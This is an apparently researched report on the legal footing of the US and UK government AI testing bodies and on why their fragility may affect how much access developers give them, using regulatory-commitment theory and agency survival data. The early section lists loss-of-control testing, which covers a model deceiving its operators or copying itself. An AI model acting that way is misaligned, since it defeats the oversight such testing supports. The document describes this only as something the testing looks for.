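# How the legal fragility of government AI evaluation bodies affects developer cooperation

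## The US and UK evaluation bodies and what they legally rest on

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. The UK body, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Both date from November 2023. No statute established either body, and neither can order a company to hand over a model, so both depend on the consent of developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

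A future government could close, defund or redirect either body without passing a law. This may make developers share less with the body and skilled staff less willing to work for it. It is hard to judge whether this happens without using the phrase "legal basis" carefully, because a body can be secure in one respect and exposed in another.

Both bodies have changed names more than once, so "the US center" and "the UK institute" are the simplest labels for them. The names and dates are these:

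- US center: US AI Safety Institute (November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (autumn 2026).
- UK institute: Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023); Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025).

### What the bodies test and why they need the developers

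Ministers set out the UK institute's remit in its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Early tests were to cover four areas: abilities that would help a criminal or an attacker, for example in hacking or biology; effects on society, such as manipulation and discrimination; how well a model's safeguards withstand attack; and loss of control, which includes a model deceiving its operators or copying itself. The US center has a narrower list. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to the capabilities and weaknesses of adversaries' systems.

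Neither body passes or fails a model. The UK government wrote that its institute would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes, and contrasts them with the European Union's AI Office, which does some of the same testing but also regulates the EU market.

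Government bodies can test some models without the developer's permission. In 2026 the US center assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and run it. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. A government tester can buy access to such a model like any other customer, but only once it is on sale and only in its finished form. That version has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and when it refuses, the tester learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. The developer also has material that customers don't see, including earlier versions of the model and the results of its own tests. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that outsiders could not verify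 those results.

Developers depend on the evaluation bodies too, at least a little. Tests that touch on national security draw on secret knowledge, and the UK government argued that only governments can run them. A developer that wants to know whether its model gives real help with a chemical weapon has few other places to find out.

Under an access agreement, a developer voluntarily lets a government body test its models. In August 2024 the US center signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented as the first of their kind. According to the American National Standards Institute's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the center would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with the developers on research into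 measuring and reducing risks. On May 5, 2026 the center signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These also cover testing before and after release, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The word "may" means that an agreement of this kind allows the developer to cooperate but does not oblige it to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that a company would face penalties for violating the AI safety bill then before California's governor, but none for breaking a voluntary memorandum. The terms of the agreements therefore don't show what developers actually supplied.

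### Who can create a public body, and who can undo it

A statute is the most durable way to set up a public body. Congress created NIST by statute, and Parliament used a 2022 Act to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder, as a separate legal person. Normally only the legislature can abolish such a body, although it can delegate that power. The 2022 Act lets a minister dissolve the agency by regulation, but not for the first ten years, the length of two full Parliaments. A government can still cut a statutory body's budget or leave its top posts vacant without abolishing it.

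A US president can also create a body by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. For example, President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of outside advisers. The next president can revoke such an order with a signature.

The next level down is a decision by a department's head to set up a unit using money, staff and legal functions the department already has. A successor can merge, rename or close the unit just as easily. The annual spending acts that fund the Commerce Department have long required it to notify the appropriations committees before it reorganizes or renames an office, but they do not require it to get Congress's permission. A British minister can also rearrange a unit inside the department without a parliamentary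 vote.

Finally, governments or companies can found a body by agreement, and each party can then leave on whatever notice the agreement requires. Government departments created the US center and the UK institute by their own decisions, but the two bodies' testing depends on agreements with developers, who consent to supply the models. A developer can withdraw that consent about as easily as the government can close the office.

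### Existence, money, powers and protection

A body's "legal basis" covers four separate questions: whether the law requires the body to exist, whether the law guarantees its funding, whether it can compel developers to give access under threat of a penalty, and whether the law keeps what developers hand over confidential. A body often has some of these protections and powers without the others. NIST, for example, is required by statute to exist but has no power to make an AI company do anything. The legal position of the two evaluation bodies at the end of 2026 was as follows.

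| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A Commerce Department decision, carried out through NIST. The Secretary of Commerce can reverse it, as can the president by instructing the Secretary. | A ministerial decision. The Technology Secretary or the prime minister can reverse it. |
| Money | A share of NIST's annual appropriation, with no standing authorization of its own. | A share of DSIT's budget. Ministers promised annual funding to the end of the decade, subject to continued need. |
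| Powers | None to compel access. Voluntary agreements only. | None to compel access. Voluntary agreements only. |
| Protection of shared information | The federal Trade Secrets Act, an exemption from freedom of information law, and the terms of each agreement. | The law of confidence, trade secret regulations, exemptions from freedom of information law, and the terms of each agreement. |

Both bodies are weak on the first three rows and considerably stronger on the fourth. Codification, which means writing an existing body into statute, would change the first row and perhaps the second. In June 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that the US center still "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", which the draft bill would supply. Whether codification would change the other two rows depends on what else the statute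 contained.

### Did the US center rest on President Biden's order?

The US center survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, so its existence did not depend on the order, though many people thought it did.

The order did not make creating the institute one of the Commerce Department's responsibilities, although the official announcements could understandably give that impression. When the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute two days after the order, the headline began "At the Direction of President Biden", and the text said the institute would support the responsibilities the order had given the department. NIST repeated this language in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, its notice naming the institute's first director.

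*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gives the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for developers, launch an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, and help make testing environments available. The provisions that assign this work do not mention an institute. A few pages later, the text explicitly orders the creation of the Homeland Security board, so the drafters clearly knew how to order a new body when they wanted one.

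The better evidence comes from January 2026, after the revocation, when the center asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites two provisions of federal statute, and no executive order, as its legal authority. The first, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1(b), covers measurement research and best practices for AI systems, including their safety and robustness to attack. The second, 15 U.S.C. 272(b-c), covers NIST's general functions, such as compiling scientific data and helping industry improve its products. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress enacted the AI provision in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law almost three years before Biden signed his order.

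Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had reached the same view within days of the revocation. David Robusto wrote in the group's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* that Commerce had created the institute under "longstanding Commerce authorities", and that its staff would therefore carry on unless Trump directed the department otherwise.

The center rested on the department's own authority, which the department used at a president's prompting. The statutes that NIST cited authorize the work but do not require a particular office to do it, so NIST could dissolve the center, move its staff to another laboratory and continue the same research under the same provisions. The January 2026 notice concerns only one request for information and is not a founding charter, so using it to identify the center's legal basis is a reasonable inference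 rather than an established fact.

This legal footing explains why the revocation did not automatically close the center, but not why the new administration kept it. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another directing officials to review all policies and actions that agencies had taken "pursuant to" the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The Secretary of Commerce could have shut the center at any point during that review. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that the revocation had not undone the institute but judged it "effectively done for anyway", given reports of coming layoffs at NIST.

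Instead, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he acted "under the direction of President Trump", kept the center within NIST and gave it a new list of tasks. As in 2023, a secretary made the decision at a president's prompting, and Congress took no part. The third name followed an executive order of September 29, 2026, which Hendrix describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). That change affected little besides vocabulary, since the center's current list of tasks matches Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

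The revocation also removed the government's legal basis for compelling developers to report to it. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilization, to make companies disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of their own adversarial tests. The requirement initially applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covered information but not access to the models, and the power to enforce it belonged to the Secretary of Commerce, not to the center. According to ARI, the department proposed a rule in September 2024 to establish regular reporting but never finalized it. The voluntary memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI could continue because they had never depended on the order.

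### What it means to be part of a department

The UK prime minister and Technology Secretary announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. In the institute's founding paper, they called the taskforce "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem" and the institute "a new institution established for the long-term". They presented the paper to Parliament, a step that informs it of a decision without seeking its approval. "Permanent" therefore described what the ministers intended, and they lost office eight months later.

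The institute is legally part of DSIT, so it cannot sign a contract, own a computer, employ anybody or appear in court in its own name. The Secretary of State does these things, and civil servants act on the minister's behalf under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case. Neither the institute's chair nor its external advisory board has an independent legal basis for refusing a minister's instruction.

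Closing either body would not remove the protection for secrets a developer had already shared. An access agreement with the UK institute is an agreement with the government, so if ministers closed the institute, the department would still owe any duty of confidence it had taken on. The US center is an office of a federal agency, and the agency's obligations would also continue if the office closed.

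The more awkward consequence is that no law separates the testers from the rest of government. The UK institute is not a regulator, but it answers to the same minister as the officials who write AI policy, and under its founding paper it is expected to give the government up-to-date information about frontier AI. Lutnick likewise told the US center to coordinate with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, and to work with Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A developer dealing with either body has to consider who else might learn what it shares.

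Informal promises may also need renewing when the body changes. Earlier in 2023, leading companies had pledged to give the UK taskforce "priority access". When the taskforce became the institute, the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for the new body. This was probably a formality, since the research team was the same, but a pledge to a body with no legal identity is easier to reopen than a contract.

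### What protects a model after a developer has shared it

In the United States, the main protections come from laws that are not specific to AI. Anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and provides it under an assurance of privacy. Internal test results that a developer supplied under a confidentiality clause would seem to qualify easily.

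That exemption only permits the agency to withhold information. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, prohibits disclosure. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The act binds the center's staff regardless of the center's name or founder, and codifying the center would not by itself strengthen that prohibition.

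A statute that expressly guaranteed confidentiality could give developers a claim to compensation if the government disclosed what they had shared. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking of property, for which the government would owe compensation, if Monsanto had submitted the data while the pesticide law expressly guaranteed confidentiality, but not if it had submitted the data earlier, when it had only the general Trade Secrets Act to rely on. No such guarantee exists for AI models, so a developer that shares one with the US center is closer to Monsanto's position before the guarantee.

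British protection relies more on civil claims. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the institute because it applies to DSIT. Section 41 exempts information that a public authority obtained from someone else if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and commercially damaging information, but under that section officials must also weigh the public interest in release. A developer can also sue for breach of confidence, or for misuse of a trade secret under 2018 regulations. Britain has no general equivalent of the American criminal statute. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers certain categories such as defense and intelligence, and the National Security Act 2023 criminalizes disclosing trade secrets only where there is a link to a foreign power. Parliament could go further, as it did when it left the Advanced Research and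 Invention Agency outside freedom of information law.

Several gaps remain in both countries. The core exemptions cover material the government obtained from the company. They cover a test report that officials wrote only to the extent that it would reveal that material. Other exemptions, for national security or internal deliberations, may cover the rest of the report, but they protect the government's interests, and the government can choose not to use them.

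These laws also mostly protect information from the press, competitors and the public. They do not clearly stop a testing body from passing a finding to another department, or a regulator from acting on something a developer volunteered. The American exemptions also do not allow an agency to withhold information from Congress. A developer that wants limits on how the government uses its information must negotiate them in the agreement, and their strength depends on the agreement's wording.

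Part of the American protection is fragile because the executive branch can revise it without a vote in Congress. Since 1987 an executive order has required agencies to warn a company before releasing its confidential information, so that it can object, and departmental regulations contain similar rules. Protection also depends on how a developer submits information. In its January 2026 notice the center warned that it would post every comment "without change or redaction", so a developer could safely answer some of the questions only in private. Confidentiality laws also can't prevent theft, and a developer that lets testers query a model on its own servers runs a much smaller risk than one that hands over the weights.

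### How to measure depth of access

The number of signed agreements is a poor measure of cooperation. Developers give up little by signing, and two developers with near-identical memoranda can share very different amounts. A more useful measure is depth of access, which has five parts.

| Measure | Shallow access | Deep access |
|---|---|---|
| How early | On release day or later | Weeks before release, while the developer can still change the model |
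| How long | A few days of testing | Several weeks, or continuing access across versions |
| Safeguards | Only the finished product, with all safeguards on | Also a version with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Internal information | Only the model's answers | Also its written reasoning, the design of its safeguards, the developer's own test results, or the weights |
| Right to publish | The developer decides what becomes public | The body can publish its findings, including unfavorable ones |

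The five do not add up to a single score, because which developer counts as more cooperative depends on what the testing is for. One developer might give testers a model without safeguards for three days and bar them from publishing, while another gives them the ordinary product for a month and lets them publish everything. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires the model without safeguards, and public accountability requires the right to publish.

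Outsiders can also see some of the five much more easily than others. Publication is visible, and developers often mention early testing when they launch a model. The internal information they provide usually becomes public only if the developer or the evaluation body describes it, and both have reasons to describe it favorably.

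## Why the expected life of an evaluation body could matter to a developer

A developer that gives an evaluation body deep access does much of the work at the start. Its engineers prepare a version of the model without safeguards and a secure way for outsiders to query it, its lawyers settle who may see what, and its safety staff learn which officials they can trust with a worrying result. Part of the benefit comes when the next model needs testing and these arrangements are already in place. If the government closes the evaluation body before then, the developer loses that part of the benefit.

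This is the basic reason to expect developers to cooperate less with a fragile body than with a secure one. Economists and political scientists developed the argument about telephone companies and federal agencies long before governments tested AI models. There are also good reasons to think the body's future matters little, since developers may cooperate because they fear a law or want benefits that arrive within weeks.

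### Why governments struggle to bind their successors

A promise is credible if the person who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a well-meaning government can fail this test even if its aims never change. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never build flood defenses. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will do better to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees.

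Patents, another of their examples, are closer to AI testing. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but inventors would invent less if they expected the government to allow this. Similarly, once a developer has handed over its internal test results, officials elsewhere in government may have good reasons to use them, perhaps in deciding what to regulate. A developer that foresees this will share less. This problem can arise without any change of government.

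Elections add a separate problem. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration alters people's expectations immediately, and that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect decisions people make today. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) recounts the political scientist Terry Moe's theory of American bureaucracy, in which politicians who expect to lose power protect their agencies with detailed legislation, professional staff and limits on oversight. A body written into statute is hard to remove because so many people can block a new American law. But the politicians who create the agency also lose some control over it, and the rigid procedures make it less effective. These drawbacks could be serious for a body whose subject changes every few months.

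In de Figueiredo's model, two parties that alternate in office each have a reason to leave the other's agencies alone if both gain enough from stable programs. Uncertainty about who will win makes this restraint easier to sustain, so a close election need not mean that a testing body will be short-lived.

Moe and Caldwell thought that statutory protection would work badly in a parliamentary system, where one party usually controls both the government and the legislature and can repeal what its predecessor passed. In *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) asked how Britain had nevertheless persuaded investors to buy its telephone network. Much of a telephone company's money is in equipment that it cannot move, so a hostile regulator could force prices below cost and in effect confiscate the investment. Investment jumped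 despite this risk, which Spiller and Vogelsang attributed partly to a run of Conservative election victories and partly to several safeguards that were weak individually but reinforced one another. The courts upheld operating licenses as they upheld contracts, senior civil servants stayed when ministers changed, and governments customarily published their plans before a major change and followed the regulator's recommendations.

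If this is right, codification would probably help the UK institute less than the US center, and a court-enforceable contract might help more. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) reached a compatible conclusion from telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and Britain. It found that long-term investment does not happen without commitment, but that many regulatory procedures can work as long as something restrains arbitrary action. *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice* (Trillas and Montoya) studied 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that indices based on law alone give a partly distorted picture of how well institutions can commit.

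The comparison with utilities is imperfect. A telephone company commits large sums for decades, whereas a developer spends little on setting up a test relative to its revenue. The developer can also withdraw access quickly, but it cannot take back what the testers have learned. The theory of regulatory commitment therefore applies better to a developer's secrets than to its engineering costs.

### Cooperation that rests on future dealings

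Access agreements resemble what economists call relational contracts, which *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". Much ordinary business works this way. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010) cites a 1963 study in which an American purchasing agent explained, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business". Each side behaves well because the other could take its business elsewhere, and neither will give up more to keep the relationship than its future is worth.

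In Malcomson's basic model, a supplier can save money by delivering poor work, and the buyer catches this only some of the time. Good work continues only if the joint future gain is at least the cost of good work divided by the chance of detection. This matters for depth of access. Suppose a developer could quietly give testers a weaker version of its AI model, and they would notice half the time. The relationship would have to be worth twice as much to keep the developer honest as it would if they always noticed. Skilled testers can therefore make up for some legal fragility, because they are more likely to notice what is missing.

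Laboratory experiments support the general idea, though the effect is much larger among experienced players. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. After every round, a known probability determined whether the same pair would play again. This corresponds to an evaluation body's chance of surviving another year. They estimated that raising the probability of another round from 0.105 to 0.895 increased predicted cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% when people played the repeated game for the first time, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth game.

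Players in these experiments apparently had to learn to take the future into account. Developers have seen very few government testing bodies begin or end, so they may be more like players in their first game than in their fifteenth. But unlike the players, developers employ people to think about such things.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the expected life of an evaluation body could matter to a developer. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real developer's costs.

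A developer pays a one-off cost *c* to set up secure access. It then gains *v* in each later year in which the body still exists. The body has a probability *s* of surviving each year, and *d* is the discount factor, meaning the value today of one dollar received next year. The first year's gain is worth *dsv* today, because it is a year away and the body may not last that long. The second year's gain is worth *d*²*s*²*v*, and so on. Adding up all the years gives a total of *dsv*/(1 − *ds*), so sharing pays if

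*c* < *dsv* / (1 − *ds*).

Let the set-up cost be 3, the yearly gain 1 and the discount factor 0.9.

| Yearly chance of survival | Average number of later years the body lasts | Value today of the future gains | Does sharing pay at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.9 | Yes |
| 0.83 | about 5 | 3.0 | Break-even |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 1.7 | No |

With these numbers, the developer shares only if it expects the body to last at least about five more years. It can't take that for granted, because *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had been terminated.

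The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of access. Giving testers only an account on the finished product might cost 0.5 instead of 3, and sharing would then be worthwhile at any yearly survival rate above 0.37. A developer facing a fragile body would therefore cut back on expensive access first and might never withdraw from its agreement.

Now suppose that refusing to share carries an expected penalty of 2, for example a one-in-five chance of losing 10. This worry is realistic, since in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The penalty reduces the net cost of sharing now to 1 and the break-even survival rate from 0.83 to about 0.56. At that rate, the body lasts little more than one further year on average. With an expected penalty above 3, the developer would share even if the body were certain to close before next year. In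 this model, the power to compel sharing can make up for the body's short expected life, whether the penalty comes from the testing body or from another part of the government.

### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is the harm that shared secrets could do. Suppose that, if the body closes, there is a one-in-ten chance that a successor uses the developer's secrets in a way that causes the developer a loss of 10. The break-even survival rate then rises from 0.83 to about 0.87. This probably understates the problem, because a government can also misuse secrets by giving the existing body new instructions, and a body that lasts longer accumulates more secrets. A statute that guaranteed the body's existence would not remove this risk unless it also restricted what officials could do with the information.

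A developer's cost may also be less specific to one body than the model assumes. A company that builds secure access for the US center can probably reuse much of it for the UK institute or for private testers, and can still use it if one of them closes. Only the part of the cost that the developer would lose belongs in *c*, so this weakens the case for worrying about fragility.

The survival rate *s* in the model is that of a working relationship, which may outlast the body's name or end before the legal entity does. A new name alone would not waste the developer's set-up costs. But a body can also lose its value while keeping its name. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models how a president who imposes policy from the center drives out moderate officials who care about policy. For a developer dealing with a body that had lost such officials, *s* would be high but *v*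 would be close to zero.

Finally, some of the benefits of cooperation may arrive immediately. If testers find a serious weakness within two weeks, the developer benefits before anyone could plausibly close the office. The argument that an evaluation body's expected life matters depends on how long the benefits take to arrive, and the theory of relational contracts cannot establish that for AI testing.

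### Sharing information to prevent a law

Companies often cooperate voluntarily because they fear something worse, such as legislation. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modeled a polluter that can either reach an agreement with a regulator or risk having the legislature impose a law. They showed that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and that the firm generally cuts pollution further when a law is more likely.

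On this view, a developer gives a testing body access because of what the legislature might do, so the body's legal weakness need not discourage cooperation. Fragility might even increase cooperation for a while, if lawmakers considered the voluntary system too weak and began drafting a statute.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model (*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, 2004), voluntary action does not rise steadily with the chance of a law. An industry can do just enough voluntarily to persuade an environmental group that campaigning for a law is not worth the cost. When a law is unlikely to pass, a little voluntary action is enough. When a law is nearly certain, the industry must do a lot, but still prefers this to the law. In between, it may do nothing and gamble that the bill will fail. For a law that would require a pollution cut of 0.5 and a campaign that would cost the group 0.05, their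 formulas give a voluntary cut of 0.17 if the bill has a 15% chance of passing, none at 50%, and 0.44 at 80%. A developer that shared less as a bill gained support would therefore not refute the theory.

The number of companies also matters. If cooperation by some companies would spare all of them a law, each would prefer to leave the work to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, gave an example with two identical firms that face a tax unless they jointly cut emissions from 20 units to 16. Each earns $96 if both take part and $64 if neither does, because they are then taxed. If only one takes part, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. In equilibrium exactly one firm takes part, which is enough to avoid the tax. By analogy, one or two developers might give deep access and spare the rest of the industry a law.

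The companies with the least to hide may also be the first to disclose information. *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements* (González, 2011) describes a model in which clean firms tell a regulator how little they pollute before it has any power over them, because they expect it to tax everyone at the same rate later. As these firms disclose, the remaining firms look dirtier on average, which gives more of them a reason to disclose too. The regulator cannot promise to ignore what it learns, so clean firms are encouraged to share information and dirty firms have a reason to withhold it.

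All of this requires a believable threat of compulsory testing. Lyon (2000) pointed out in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary programs because political opposition rules out anything stronger. A voluntary testing regime is therefore poor evidence that companies fear a compulsory one.

### What compulsion might cost

If the legislature did pass a law, developers might give only what it required. Malcomson's survey indirectly supports this worry, since a contract cannot make payment depend on quality that no court can verify. Similarly, a statute could require a developer to supply a particular version of its model 30 days before release, and a court could check whether it had, but it would be much harder to require an engineer to mention that the testers had overlooked the most worrying behavior.

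A developer that cooperates voluntarily to prevent a law has a reason to do the minimum. Compulsion at least requires something from companies that would otherwise give nothing, and informal cooperation can continue beyond what the law requires. The Japanese manufacturers in Malcomson's survey signed basic contracts with their suppliers and separately gave the most trusted ones more responsible work. Those were agreements between businesses, not state orders, so they show only that formal obligations and goodwill can coexist.

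### Cooperation for expertise or reputation

Developers may find the testing useful. Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* says that companies enter agreements with regulators partly to develop new skills ahead of their competitors and to show customers that they behave responsibly. An AI developer can learn from officials with secret knowledge of weapons, and it can announce when it launches a model that the government tested the model first.

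A developer that cooperates to gain a reputation for openness or to draw on the body's expertise does not need the body to exist in five years. The reputation might not even require good testing, as long as customers believe the testing is good. Expertise depends on the body's staff, however, so legal fragility could matter indirectly. If specialists leave because they expect the body to close, a developer that wanted their expertise loses its reason to cooperate, even though it never cared about the body's legal status.

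### What each theory predicts

The theories overlap, and a developer could act on several motives at once. They do predict different patterns of access.

| Main influence on the developer | What would increase access | What would reduce it | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected life of the body | A more secure existence or budget, even without new powers | Credible reports of closure or deep cuts | Expensive, slow-to-repay access falls first, before any closure |
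| Misuse of secrets | Enforceable limits on who may use the information | Closer ties to regulators or other departments | Developers let testers query models but withhold weights and internal documents |
| Fear of a law | Usually, a stronger chance of legislation | The threat disappears | A few developers may cooperate on behalf of all |
| Legal compulsion | A longer list of requirements | A narrower law | Developers supply the listed items at the deadline and little else |
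| Expertise | Skilled testers and secret knowledge | The departure of specialists | Deep access in a few fields, such as chemical weapons |
| Reputation | Public interest in safety | Public distrust of the body | Developers favor forms of access that they can announce |

Some events fit both explanations. In early 2025, for example, compulsory reporting lost its legal basis just as the US center began to look likely to close. A fall in access at that time would be consistent with both the expected-life theory and the theory that developers respond to threats.

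The renaming in June 2025 is a better test, because Lutnick's decision to keep the center improved its prospects without giving it any power to compel cooperation. An increase in access soon afterwards would support the expected-life theory if the center's expertise and the chance of a new law had stayed about the same. A statute that codified the center without giving it new powers would be a better test still. It should lead developers to offer more burdensome kinds of access if they care mainly about the center's survival, but make little difference to what they share if penalties or expertise matter more to them.

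Comparing what one developer gives the US center and the UK institute for the same model would also help, because the company and its technology stay the same while the two governments' commitment to their bodies varies. The comparison is imperfect because the bodies also differ in expertise, and the US government has more power over an American company than the British government does.

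## How long public bodies last, and what happened to earlier ones

In the worked example, a developer that paid 3 to set up deep access needed the evaluation body to have an 83% chance of surviving each year to break even. The history of other public bodies roughly shows whether real survival rates are above or below that, and how much a statute improves them. Political scientists have traced more than a thousand American and British bodies, and individual cases show what happened to the staff and the work.

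### American agencies since 1946

Lewis took his data from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, which also lists agencies that no longer exist. He traced 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of that period. He reported this as 62%, but 251 is 59% of 426, and he used 59% when he returned to the data in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004).

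He then estimated what changed an agency's hazard rate, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has survived until then.

| Circumstance | Yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| Founded by statute instead of executive act | About half |
| President from a different party than the founding president | 67% higher |
| Same party controls the presidency and Congress | About double |
| Country at war | About two and a half times |

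An agency's risk of termination more than tripled when one party had full control of government at its founding and the other party had full control later.

Lewis's figures allow a rough estimate of the average yearly risk that an agency ends, which he did not report. His main analysis covers 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), or about 4% a year. Statutory agencies made up 42% of the total. If they faced half the risk of the others, the yearly risk was roughly 5% for agencies founded by executive act and 2.5% for those founded by statute.

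Both figures are far below the 17% risk at which the developer in the worked example stops sharing. By halving the risk from 5% to 2.5%, codification would raise the value of the future gains from 5.9 to 7.2, or about a fifth, but the developer would have cooperated anyway. Only a severe political shift would bring the risk near the threshold. A complete switch in party control might raise it to around 15% a year for an agency founded by executive act. The US center has faced much of that risk since January 2025, when a president of the other party took office with a friendly Congress, and it still existed at the end of 2026.

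These rates may not apply to a small testing office. Lewis left out advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too minor for the directory, so he would probably have left out the US center. He also did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved intact to another department, so the center's name changes would not count as endings. But an agency could also lose most of its staff, or its purpose, without being counted among the 251.

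### Whether the statute itself makes the difference

Statutory bodies may last longer because they had more support to begin with. Congress rarely passes a law to create an agency that few members want, and the members who voted for it can keep defending its budget for years. An agency that a department head set up alone may never have had that support in Congress.

Lewis tried to address this problem in his 2004 article by comparing agencies while holding constant whether they regulated an industry or judged disputes, and whether different parties held the presidency and Congress when the agency began. In other versions he controlled for the size of the majority in Congress and the year of founding. Statutory agencies still lasted longer, and were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive for fifteen years. But Lewis had no measure of how strongly an agency's clients supported it,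 which he acknowledged would have been the ideal control. A 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found no difference between agencies founded by statute and those founded by executive action, although its sample contained too many long-lived agencies.

For a developer, it may not matter much whether a body lasts longer because of its statute or because of the political support that got the statute passed. If Congress codified the US center, that would show that the center had such support, and a developer could reasonably expect it to last longer either way. A legislator deciding whether codification is worth the effort does need to know what the statute itself adds, and these studies can't show that.

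Lewis attributed agencies' survival only partly to the difficulty of repeal. He argued that Congress has little desire to close agencies that presidents cannot easily control, because their policies stay close to what Congress wants. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms lasted longer, as did agencies that had to include members of both parties, although neither rule makes an agency legally harder to close. Lewis also estimated that a regulatory agency had a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. The US center does not regulate anyone, and the Secretary of Commerce can replace its director. A statute that only established the center would not change either fact.

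The rules for closing agencies also changed during the period Lewis studied. For most of the years from 1945 to 1984, a president could send Congress a plan to abolish a statutory agency, and the plan took effect unless Congress objected in time. That authority lapsed after a Supreme Court decision in 1983. A president now needs a new law to abolish a statutory agency outright, so the average for the whole period may understate how much formal protection a statute gives today.

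### British bodies and new ministers

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They recorded 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years, or about 7% a year. This rate is not directly comparable with the American figure because they counted all mergers, splits and replacements as endings.

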